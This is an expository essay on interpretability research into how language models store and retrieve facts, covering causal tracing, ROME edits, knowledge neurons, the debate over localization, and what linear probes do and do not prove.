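This turns (1, 0) into (0, 4) and (1, 1) into (4, 0), so the model now places the Space Needle in Paris and still places Pike Place Market in Seattle. The edit has rank one because every row of the change is a multiple of (1, −1).

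A real layer has too many keys to keep the value for each one exactly unchanged, so the formula keeps the total squared error small, with *C* estimated from Wikipedia text. Because nobody can write down the right v\* by hand, Meng and colleagues search for a value that makes "Paris" likely after the prompt and hardly changes what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a".

They tested the method on 7,500 false facts. The table shows how often the new, false object became more probable than the true one, both on the original prompt and on rephrased prompts. It also shows how often the true object stayed more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected. Fine-tuning means ordinary further training on the new fact.

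| GPT-2 XL | Original prompt | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| After ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After the model was edited to give medicine as Pierre Curie's field, it wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, a claim that went well beyond the wording of the edit. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as before. But the edits work in only one direction. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris does not change what it gives as the iconic landmark in Seattle. This makes sense if the subject's name provides the key, since a prompt that starts from Seattle produces a different key.

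The edit shows that changing one layer can be enough to change an answer, but it doesn't show that the layer held the original fact. The tracing is also less stable than the averages suggest. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing locates the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is in layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt is worded.

### From the prompt to the answer

Causal tracing finds important states at the end of the subject and at the end of the prompt. The object has to get from the first position to the second, and only attention can move it. The attention part of a layer consists of several heads. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, multiplies the numbers at those positions by its own matrix, and adds the weighted results to the current position. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations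 in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed this process in GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

When the model processes "Music", the early feed-forward layers add information about the company to that position. The words "is owned by" come later in the sentence and cannot affect this step, so the model has to add many facts about Beats Music before anything indicates which one it will need. For the subject "Iron Man", the top-scoring words at the position of "Man" in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark". In the later layers, typically close to half of the 50 top-scoring words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Removing the contributions of early feed-forward layers lowered this share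 by about 88%, while removing those of attention lowered it by less than 30%.

Information about the relation, "is owned by", collects at the last word, "by". Geva and colleagues showed this by preventing the last position from attending to certain words for a few layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the correct answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, with the greatest effect in later layers. The last position therefore seems to take in the relation first and the subject afterwards.

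Finally, attention at "by" draws on the enriched representation at "Music" and adds "Apple". In 68.2% of prompts, the model's eventual answer was the top-scoring word in the attention output of at least one GPT-2 XL layer. Attention must do more than copy the answer, which ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's position. Some of the facts seem to be stored in the attention heads, since in about 30% of these cases GPT-2 XL had a head whose weights linked the subject to the object.

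*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still gives roughly this sequence as the canonical picture, with several refinements. One is that the last step is less selective than it first appeared. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" in the open model Pythia-2.8B. They found four mechanisms that each add to the score of "Italy". Some heads draw mainly on the subject and raise the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others draw mainly on the relation and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both, and feed-forward layers also raise the scores of many countries. "Italy" scores highest because all four mechanisms contribute to it, much as two neurons did for "Baku".

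The heads that draw on the subject are active even when their information is irrelevant. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". The model can therefore often find the answer without storing the triple as a unit. One part supplies things connected with the Colosseum, another supplies countries, and the answer belongs to both groups.

Overlap cannot be enough for every fact. Marie Curie was born in Poland and worked in France, so both countries are connected with her, and a head that raises the scores of all countries would not help choose between them. The choice has to depend on the subject and the relation together. The mixed heads may provide this, since they often favor the correct object over others of the same type.

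Facts that change over time, such as who a country's president is, raise a similar problem because the right answer depends on the year. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) finds two routes by which a year in the prompt affects the answer in four open models. The year can change the representation of the subject, or the last position can take in the year directly, and feed-forward layers then turn it into a preference for one object. For most prompts, the models use both routes, and the contributions again add together.

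The layers that contribute most to recalling a fact also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared several model families and found that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, the earliest attention layers contribute more to recall than the feed-forward layers do.

### Trying to take the lookup apart

We still need to know how the early feed-forward layers get from a name to facts about the person. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work this out neuron by neuron for a narrow case. They studied how Pythia-2.8B retrieves whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. They found that the first two attention layers combine the parts of the name at its last position. Five feed-forward layers then produce a direction that indicates the sport, and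 later attention heads carry this to the end of the prompt.

Nanda and colleagues could not explain what the five layers do. One possibility was that certain neurons detect "Michael" followed by "Jordan" and directly output everything the model has stored about him. The same neurons should then matter for every fact about Jordan, but the neurons that mattered for one fact correlated little with those that mattered for another. Another possibility was that the first of these layers turn each full name into an arbitrary code, which the later layers look up. In that case, the athlete's sport should be unreadable until the lookup begins. However, a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, predicted the sport with accuracy that already improved across the layers that were supposed to be producing the code. They suspect that the second idea is partly true, but could not establish to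 what extent.

They think the difficulty comes from the task. A curve detector's weights are understandable because one rule covers all curves, but no such rule links names to sports. Learning that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help the network work out that George Brett played baseball, so it has to store each case separately, and there may be many ways to do this that look disordered from outside. They advised treating these early layers as a lookup table and studying what later layers do with the results. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) repeated the probing on Gemma and Llama 3 models and found that the sport becomes readable in similar early layers, though some later attention heads also affected it. In a later comment, Nanda called the results "fairly negative". Nanda also remarked that ROME mostly inserts a new fact strong enough to override the old one.

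Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results about single neurons in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for neurons that are strongly and consistently active across different prompts about one person or place. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found one for Barack Obama in an early layer, and their search usually found the same neuron when they misspelled his name. Multiplying its activation by −3 reduced a score for recalling facts about Obama from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. They tested 200 neurons, one per name, and 131 had a similarly specific effect.

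They also replaced the name in a question with "X", gave "X" the average representation of many names, and switched on one neuron there. On questions the model could answer with the real name, the correct answer was among the model's top five words 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on a neuron for somebody else. The evidence was weaker in the six other models they examined.

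A neuron like this seems to identify the subject more than it stores facts about the subject. Once the Obama neuron is active, the rest of the network still has to produce the name of Obama's wife, which appears to take several layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked two models questions such as what Angela Merkel's mother tongue is. At Merkel's position, they replaced the input to some of the layers with what it would have been for Bill Gates. They then looked for a set of layers that could together still produce "German", but not if any one of them was dropped. Counting the initial representation of the name as a layer, these sets averaged about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, and the layers were often not consecutive.

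In about 80% of cases, a second set of layers could also retrieve the fact. Hochman and colleagues conclude that the common view that facts are stored in specific feed-forward layers is misleading. But they do not know whether the models ever use the backup layers when nobody is interfering.

The feed-forward layer may instead hold no particular facts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained small one-layer models on made-up facts and found that each subject's initial list of numbers came to contain all its objects, added together. The feed-forward layer only picked out the object that matched the relation. When they kept this layer fixed and gave the subjects suitable new lists, it retrieved a new set of facts without further training. Its keys had come to respond to relations, and its values contained no facts about particular subjects.

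Real models probably do not work quite like this, because most names consist of several word fragments, which the model has to combine before it can retrieve anything. Geva and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-2 XL's initial representations of a subject contain far fewer related words than its later ones. But an early layer could build up a list of related words, and a later layer could select from it.

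Researchers can also construct a fact-storing layer by hand. The layers in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) work inside a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network that language models use. Olah and colleagues similarly built a curve detector by hand, but they could compare it with one that training had produced. Extending the hand-built layers to explain pretrained language models is still future work.

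### A detector joined to an answer

The formula for the feed-forward layer gives the best mechanical reason to think that recognition and factual storage are the same thing. A key is a list of incoming weights, and f(x · k) rises when a certain pattern is present, so every key is a feature detector in the same sense as the dog-head unit in InceptionV1. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an idealized example in which one neuron detects the Golden Gate Bridge and a single large weight connects it to a feature for being in San Francisco. On this account, a stored fact is a detector plus an association. The dog-head unit also has outgoing weights, which help raise the scores of dog breeds, so it is hard to name a component that the language model has and the image network lacks.

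Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, makes a similar point about any layer of weights. If xᵢ is the activation of feature *i* and wᵢₖ is the weight from it to feature *k* in the next layer, then

yₖ = x₁w₁ₖ + x₂w₂ₖ + … + xₙwₙₖ

We can compute a layer's outputs one at a time by measuring how well the inputs match each output's pattern, which Beckmann calls feature combination. We can also go through the inputs and add each one's whole row of outgoing weights to the outputs, which Beckmann calls feature recall. Both methods give the same numbers. A network that classifies handwritten digits might have a circle detector that raises the scores of 0, 6, 8 and 9, and it would be fair to say that the network recalls which digits contain circles.

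Beckmann suggests that a measurement might still separate the two. For each output feature, one divides the largest incoming weight by the sum of all of them, ignoring signs:

ratio = maxᵢ |wᵢₖ| / Σᵢ |wᵢₖ|

A high ratio means that one input has most of the influence on the unit, which suggests recall. The made-up curve detector, with its ten weights of size 1, gets 1/10. But a San Francisco feature with a weight of 1 from each of a hundred stored landmarks would get only 1/100, although it is a clear case of recall. Beckmann mentions a variant that works better, which multiplies each weight by its input's current activation. With only the Golden Gate Bridge active, the San Francisco feature gets 1, while a curve detector looking at a complete arc gets 1/5. However, a unit that only passes on the signal from one dog-head detector would also get 1, even though it retrieves nothing.

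The dog-head unit lacks an association with anything absent from the input. When it raises the score of "beagle", that score is about the animal in the picture, and someone who knows what beagles look like can check it by looking. But nobody could work out "Dublin" from the words "The capital of Ireland is" alone, so the language model's weights have to supply it.

The word "beagle" is not in the photograph either, but it only names the group into which the network has sorted the picture. If we shuffled the thousand labels, the network would still sort photographs into the same groups, and we would just need a new list of names for them. Shuffling the capitals in a language model would make it wrong about nearly every country, because a capital is more than a label for its country. Dublin is a separate thing in the world from Ireland, with its own river and history, and the model can also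 recognize it when a text mentions it.

In principle, the image network could have an association of this kind. Suppose a strong weight connected the dog-head unit to a unit for having two eyes, so that the second unit became active even when a dog was in profile with one eye showing. The network would then supply something about dogs that the photograph does not show. This would take only one more weight, but training on ImageNet's labels is unlikely to produce it because the labels do not depend on how many eyes are hidden.

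## What does finding a location for knowledge prove?

The statement that knowledge of dogs is in the dog-head unit, or that the Space Needle's location is in the layer that ROME edits, can mean different things depending on how researchers support it. If they can read the information out of a small set of units, they have evidence of representational localization. If interfering with a small set of units changes the relevant behavior as they predicted, they have evidence of causal localization. If changing a small set of parameters changes the knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact, they have evidence of editable localization.

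These can come apart even in a tiny network. Suppose a network has to answer "Baku" for Azerbaijan and "Tbilisi" for Georgia, and has three neurons:

| Neuron | Activation for Azerbaijan | Activation for Georgia | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | −1 |

The network multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. It outputs "Baku" if the total is positive and "Tbilisi" if it is negative. The total is 0 + 4 − 2 = 2 for Azerbaijan and 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 for Georgia, so both answers are right.

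The capital can be identified from A's activation, but switching A off changes nothing because its weight is zero. C's activation is the same for both countries, so it gives no information about capitals. But switching C off brings Georgia's total to 0, and the network no longer has an answer.

Suppose an engineer wants the network to give Tbilisi as the capital of Azerbaijan. Changing A's weight to −3 is enough, because Azerbaijan's total becomes −6 + 4 − 2 = −4 while Georgia's stays at −2. The edit is clean, although A played no part in the original answer. B still pushes towards "Baku" as strongly as before, but the edit outweighs it. An engineer who tried only A might conclude that the fact had been stored there.

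### The argument over knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues offered all three sorts of evidence for their knowledge neurons in BERT. Texts that expressed a fact activated its neurons, switching the neurons off made the answer less probable, and changing their outgoing weights sometimes changed the answer. In 2021, Hubinger called their paper probably the most exciting machine learning paper of the year so far, and was especially impressed that one could apparently rewrite a fact by subtracting the old answer's list of numbers from the neurons' outgoing weights and adding the new answer's. Erasing the neurons for a whole relation, such as place of birth, seemed to remove 40% to 60% of the model's facts of that type. Hubinger hoped that engineers could eventually use something similar to ensure that an AI system does not model humans.

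Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was more skeptical. In the version they were discussing, switching off about six neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by only about 40%. (The later version, the source of the figures in the previous section, has about four neurons and a fall of 29%.) If the probability of "Dublin" falls from 0.50 to 0.30, "Dublin" may well still be the model's first choice, so the model still has a good deal of information about Ireland's capital. Christiano added that a working model can be fragile, as Neuron C shows on a small scale, so even a complete failure would not show that the knowledge was in those six neurons.

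Christiano also thought that the neurons might do many other things. Switching them off lowered the probability of the correct answers to other questions by 0.4%, which sounds negligible. But six neurons are only about 0.02% of the total, and BERT's training randomly switches off a tenth of its activations at a time, so the model should tolerate much larger losses. A tenth of BERT's neurons makes about 614 groups of six. If every group did the same damage, the fraction of the probability left would be

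0.996⁶¹⁴ ≈ 0.085

That is a twelvefold reduction. Christiano's rough estimate was fiftyfold, but either would be far too much for a model trained in this way. The six neurons therefore seem to matter more than most, even for facts supposedly unrelated to them.

The texts that activated the neurons were also weak evidence. As Christiano described the test, it used 20 texts that all mentioned both Azerbaijan and Baku, and the ones that also contained the word "capital" activated the neurons most. A neuron selected because it responds to those three words together will respond less when one of them is missing, whatever its function. Christiano was also unimpressed that doubling the activations helped, because doubling any neurons that already push the model towards the right answer will make them push harder.

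The evidence from editing was the thinnest, with only three examples and no overall success rate. In all three, the edit replaced a wrong answer with the right one, to which the model had likely already given a substantial probability. Adding the numbers that represent the new answer to the outgoing weights of any active neuron should make that answer more likely, so a few successes would not distinguish the knowledge neurons from other active neurons.

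Hubinger accepted much of this. Hubinger replied that finding the first 40% of where a fact is stored would still be progress, but that the paper might not have done even that. Hubinger agreed that the 0.4% was rather large, but thought it counted in the paper's favor that single neurons had worked at all, since one might have expected to need combinations of them. Hubinger admitted perhaps being too trusting, added "Maybe not" to the original praise, and noted that further experiments could test all the objections.

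A fall in probability does not measure a share of what the model stores, so the idea of a first 40% is misleading. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where two neurons each contribute 2 to the score *s*. Removing one neuron halves the score but lowers the probability only from 0.98 to 0.88, or about 10%.

Dai and colleagues answered some of the objections in the later version. They sampled ten facts for each relation and edited about four neurons per fact. If *v* is a neuron's list of outgoing weights, *t* the list of numbers for the old answer and *t′* the list for the new one, the edit was

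v_new = v − t + 8t′

The model's answer changed in 48.5% of cases, and the new answer ranked first in 34.4%. When the same edit was made to random neurons, the rates were 4.7% and 0.0%. This is evidence that the choice of neurons matters, but it does not fully answer Christiano's objection, which was about active neurons. A random neuron may be nearly inactive on the prompt, so changing its outgoing weights would hardly affect the answer. A fairer comparison would be with edits to other neurons that are just as active.

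The new results on erasing relations look better. Setting the outgoing weights of 20 neurons for place of birth to zero raised the model's perplexity on that relation by 106.6%, which means the typical probability it gave the correct word fell by about half. Perplexity on other relations rose by 1.1%. For work location, the increases were 141.2% on that relation and 10.1% on others. These neurons seem fairly specific, though to a type of question rather than to a single fact.

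### What else can the method locate?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. In English, "this" and "that" go with singular nouns, and "these" and "those" with plural ones. In BERT, the method picked out the same neuron for every noun they paired with "these" or "those". It picked out a second neuron for 93% of the nouns they paired with "this" and 75% of the nouns they paired with "that". Both neurons were in the upper layers, where the method also finds neurons for facts.

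Switching off the plural neuron made "two", "both" and "several" less probable and most singular words more probable, so the neuron affects many more words than the four used to find it. But switching off the neurons for number reversed the model's choice between the singular and plural word in at most 5.2% of the test sentences. It also made "scattered" less probable, although the word can come before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Because "scattered" is more common before plural nouns, Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together, and that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

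That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. A model could well have one neuron for plurals and another for Dublin, since it has to learn grammar as well as facts. The experiment does show that the method finds neurons that make a certain word more probable in a certain context, whatever the reason. A researcher who has found such neurons still needs other evidence that the reason is a fact about the world.

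If the neurons belong to a fact, the method should find the same ones however the question is worded. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Capability Localization*, using GPT-J and 1,000 facts, each worded in five ways. The method of Dai and colleagues found about 15 neurons per prompt, and two wordings of the same fact shared 37.3% of them on average. For causal tracing, the overlap among the three layers with the largest effects was 32.7%. For a third method, which looks for a whole chain of components, it was 7.2%.

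Huang and colleagues infer that individual facts cannot be localized. But the overlap is well above chance. GPT-J has 28 layers, so two random choices of three layers would overlap by about 11% on average, and two random choices of 15 neurons out of hundreds of thousands would almost never share one. The sites therefore seem to depend partly on the wording and partly on something the wordings have in common. That may be the fact, or just the subject's name, which appears in every version.

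They propose instead that a model's capabilities have locations even if its individual facts do not. They averaged each neuron's contribution over a collection of math problems, of programs, or of texts labeled with emotions, and kept the neurons with extreme scores. When they split a collection in half, each half yielded nearly the same neurons. For one set of math problems in Llama 2 7B, the overlap was 96.42%.

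The comparison with single facts is uneven, however, because an average over hundreds of problems will be more stable than a result from one sentence. A fair comparison would average over hundreds of wordings of a single fact, and nobody knows how high the overlap would then be.

The erasure results also make it doubtful that the neurons belong to particular capabilities. In Llama 2 13B, setting the emotion neurons to zero reduced accuracy on the emotion task from 31.96% to 5.38%, while removing random neurons did no harm. But in the 7B model, removing the math neurons reduced accuracy on emotions by 16 percentage points, compared with 14 for the emotion neurons themselves. Accuracy on the math problems could not fall because it was already zero. Training only the math neurons gave somewhat better evidence that they are specific to math, since it raised accuracy on a different set of math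 problems by 22 points and slightly lowered it on emotions. But it also raised accuracy on code by 12 points. The method may mostly find neurons that the model needs for many tasks.

Redundancy also makes ablation hard to interpret. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes distinct sets of neurons that can store the same fact while also helping to store different ones. If this is common, it would explain both of Christiano's main observations. Switching off one set would leave the answer fairly probable because another set still supports it, and it would do some damage to other facts. In such a model, a researcher could find a set of neurons that does contribute to a fact and still be wrong to call it the place where the model stores that fact.

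### Editing a fact somewhere else

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to help choose which layers to edit, and the edits worked. If the edits worked because tracing had found the facts, an edit should work better in a layer with a strong tracing effect than in one with a weak effect. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this prediction in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For many of these facts, the tracing effect was strongest well outside the layers that people usually edit.

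They used ROME to insert a false answer in each of several layers, one at a time, and scored every edit by how much of the possible increase in probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

Here P is the probability of the false answer. If P rises from 0.02 to 0.99, the score is 0.97 / 0.98, or about 0.99. Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in these scores they could predict from the layer they had edited and the strength of the tracing effect. The layer alone accounted for 94.7%, the tracing effect alone for 1.6%, and both together for 94.8%, so the tracing effect added almost nothing. In layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13).

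ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation among the other layers for tracing to predict. But tracing also predicted little when they repeated the test with other editing methods, on reworded prompts, and with different goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. It never added more than 3.2 percentage points in any of these variants.

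The tracing results were most useful for a rather artificial goal: making the model give the right answer even after someone had added noise to the subject's name. This is close to what causal tracing does. Even then, Hase and colleagues would have done better to ignore the results and always edit an early or middle layer.

Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what the model gathers in others, much as neuron A outweighed B. Causal tracing finds where activations carry the information while the model processes a prompt, but an engineer wants to know where changing the weights will alter the answer. Tracing did help with choosing a position, since ROME works better on average at the last word of the subject, which tracing had highlighted. It didn't show which layer to edit for a particular fact. These experiments covered only short English prompts and two fairly small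 models, so larger models might behave differently.

A successful edit may also fail to carry over to other ways of expressing the same fact. Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL give Rome as the capital of Canada. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada's federalist system of government". They also edited the model to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist when asked about tooth pain.

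In tests on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, the models gave the new answer to the original prompt in 96% to 100% of cases after editing with ROME, but they got the reversed statement right in only 24% to 34%. When the edit changed a person's field of work, such as Anaxagoras's from philosophy to linguistics, the models gave the matching occupation in 52% to 58% of cases.

The reversed statements are a harsh test. The edit did not specify that Rome was no longer the capital of Italy, so the edited model could consistently continue "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". The sentences about Ottawa and tooth pain are stronger evidence that the edit did not replace a fact. If a region of the network held the fact that dentists treat toothache, and the edit had replaced it, changing "toothache" to "tooth pain" should not have restored the original answer. The edit seems to have changed a link between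 particular words and an answer.

Even a thorough edit would be weak evidence for a location if the same edit worked just as well elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied this in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They looked at whether the model gave truthful answers to questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Earlier researchers had made the model more truthful by training a probe on each head, picking the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, and shifting those activations towards their average for true answers. Wang and Veitch first tried the same kind of shift at 16 random heads, and it often had no noticeable effect, which initially suggested that the chosen heads were special.

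They suspected that the shift was a bad edit for most heads, so they looked for the best possible edit by training it on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. The edit could act only through the selected heads. It worked about as well at the 16 probed heads as giving the whole model similar training, and it often worked just as well at 16 random heads.

Editing sixteen heads might allow too much freedom, so they also tried editing one head at a time. Of 24 heads picked at random, five were each as effective to edit as the whole model, though the probe could not separate true from false answers particularly well in any of them. If the sample was typical, about 200 of the model's heads would work as well. The heads chosen by probing still had a slight advantage when the model only had to rank answers that someone else had written.

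However, an edit at one head is less local than it sounds. Let *o* be the combined output of all the heads in a layer and *W* the matrix that passes this output on. The edit adds

(a · o)Wb

to the layer's result, where training chooses the lists *a* and *b*. Wang and Veitch require *b* to be zero outside the selected heads, but place no such restriction on *a*. The edit therefore acts through one head, while its strength can depend on information from every head in the layer. Truthfulness is also a broad tendency that could plausibly involve much of the network, and a single capital might not be as easy to change from anywhere. Still, the experiment undermines the general argument from a successful edit to a location. The probed heads had passed that test as well as anyone could ask, and it turned out that many others could pass it too.

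### The same tests for a dog detector and a capital

Suppose one research team finds a unit that seems to detect dogs, and another finds a few neurons that seem to store the name of Azerbaijan's capital. Both teams want to know what they have located.

To see whether they can tell from the unit's activation if a picture contains a dog, the first team needs varied pictures: dogs on grass, on carpets and in people's arms, from the front and the side, as well as wolves, cats and empty lawns. If the activation separates the dogs from everything else, the team can conclude that the unit carries information about whether pictures of this sort contain a dog, but not yet that the network uses this information.

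The second team has no equivalent of the empty lawn, because the capital of Azerbaijan is Baku in every prompt. If they vary the wording, they may find that the neurons are active for every question about Azerbaijan's capital, but that would only show that the neurons respond to the question. To show that the neurons carry the answer, the team would have to include other countries and test whether a readout can recover the right capital from the neurons each time. A readout trained on the list of capitals could pass this test if the neurons carried only the name of the country, so it should also work for countries that were not in its training data.

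The teams can next switch off what they have found. The first team should predict that the network will fail to recognize dogs but will do as well as before on cats, fish and cars. They can also activate the unit while the network processes a picture of an empty lawn. If the network answers "dog", and activating other units just as strongly does not have this effect, they can say that the unit plays a part in how the network recognizes dogs. If switching the unit off has no effect, they should try switching off several units together before concluding that it is irrelevant.

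The second team learns little from the original question, because the model could fail it for many reasons. They need related questions whose answers would distinguish between these reasons. The table shows what should happen under four simple hypotheses when the team switches the neurons off.

| What the neurons contribute | Capital of Azerbaijan | Currency of Azerbaijan | Capital of Georgia | Largest city on the Caspian Sea (Baku) |
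|---|---|---|---|---|
| This fact alone | fails | works | works | works |
| Anything about Azerbaijan | fails | fails | works | works |
| Capitals in general | fails | works | fails | works |
| The word "Baku" | fails | works | works | fails |

Neurons that only recognized Azerbaijan would produce the pattern in the second row, because the model also has to recognize the country to name its currency.

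The team should ask each question in several wordings. If the model fails only on the capital of Azerbaijan, and fails in every wording, they can say that the model depends on these neurons for that specific fact. Real results will be less tidy. The neurons might matter a lot for Azerbaijan's capital and a little for Georgia's, which would fit a mixture of hypotheses. The team would then do better to report the size of each effect than to choose a single label. They should also switch off other neurons that are equally active on the same prompts, because any large disturbance might make the model fail.

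Finally, both teams can try an edit. The first might change the weights around the dog unit so that the network no longer classifies poodles as dogs. They would test this on new pictures of poodles, on other dogs with curly coats, and on sheep. If it works, they can say that changing these weights is enough to move the boundary of the network's dog category. They should also try an equally large change to other weights, since that might work just as well.

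The second team might edit the model to give Ganja as the capital of Azerbaijan. They would then reword the question, check the model's answer for Georgia's capital, and ask which country Ganja is the capital of. They too should try the best edit they can find in other places. If only their chosen weights allow a clean edit, they have found an unusually good place to change the answer, but they would still need the other tests to learn whether the original answer came from there.

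The second team also has a harder time deciding whether the edit has succeeded. The first team can check whether each new picture shows a poodle. But suppose the edited model gives Ganja as the capital of Azerbaijan and still places the country's parliament in Baku. That answer could be left over from the old fact, or it could be consistent with the new one. The Dutch parliament, for example, meets in The Hague, although the capital is Amsterdam.

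## What does a successful probe prove?

Both research teams needed a readout, something that turns the activations of a few neurons into an answer. The usual choice is a linear probe. Like a neuron, it adds up weighted activations and a bias, but it turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here *h* is the list of activations. Researchers find *w* and *b* by training on labeled examples while the network stays fixed. The weights *w* form a direction in the sense used so far. In the earlier example with neurons A and B, A − B was 4 for both dogs and 0 for the fish. A probe with w = (1, −1) and b = −2 gives each dog a probability of σ(2), or about 0.88, and the fish σ(−2), or about 0.12.

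If a linear probe is accurate on new examples, a weighted sum of the probed activations is enough to predict the label on similar examples. This is evidence that those activations represent the information. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the network computed the label or the probe learned to compute it from other features. It also doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

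### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. There were 45 possible labels. For comparison, they made up a control task by drawing a random label for each word in the vocabulary and using it wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might be number 17 in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorizing its label. They then computed

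selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. This measure is unrelated to the selectivity of units in image networks. A linear probe on ELMo labeled the part of speech of 97.2% of words correctly and got 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the one with the hidden layer could have learned nearly any labels, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo.

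The control can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may be more accurate on the first layer only because they can identify individual words more easily there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task of this kind doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds that it is less clear how to build such a control for a property of a whole sentence. This matters for truth, because a probe for truth is normally tested on sentences it wasn't trained on, so it can't have memorized their labels.

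Belinkov's review also describes simpler comparisons. Probes can extract a good deal of information from networks with random weights, so an accuracy of 87.8%, for example, means little until we know how accurate a probe would be on an untrained network. In another experiment, researchers trained networks on data in which some property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still read the property from the activations. A network may carry information from its input simply because nothing removed it.

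### Does the network use what the probe finds?

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by removing the information, a method they call *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They train a linear probe for a property, remove the probe's direction from the activations, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing. For a direction *w*, each removal is

h_new = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

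With w = (1, −1), the dog on grass goes from (4, 0) to (2, 2), the dog on a carpet goes from (8, 4) to (6, 6), and the fish stays at (4, 4). A − B is now 0 for all three, so each animal is described by a single number, which is 2 and 6 for the dogs and 4 for the fish. No threshold on that number separates both dogs from the fish. The rule "anything far from 4 is a dog" would still work, because the method removes only the information that a linear probe can read.

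Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT was right 94% of the time, because the word was visible in the input in this test. As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
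|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT seems to use parts of speech. It hardly seems to use information about where phrases start at this stage, although a probe can read it well. With the word to be predicted hidden, removing that information lowered accuracy only from 57.7% to 56.9%. The large effect of removing grammatical relations is weak evidence that BERT uses them, because it meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones did almost as much harm. Across the six properties studied, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much the model depended on the property.

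### Reading a board and reading a verdict

Some researchers have trained language models on records of the board game Othello and used probes to read the positions of the pieces. The models receive only lists of moves, but anyone who knows the rules can work out the board from those moves. The input therefore determines what the probe should read, as it does when a probe detects a dog in a photograph.

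A truth probe, by contrast, is supposed to separate the activations for "The city of Toronto is in Canada" from those for "The city of Chicago is in Canada". The sentences themselves don't show which is true, so the model has to supply the fact from its weights. Researchers can look up whether a sentence is true. They usually also want to know whether the model treats it as true, but they train the probe on labels for whether it is true.

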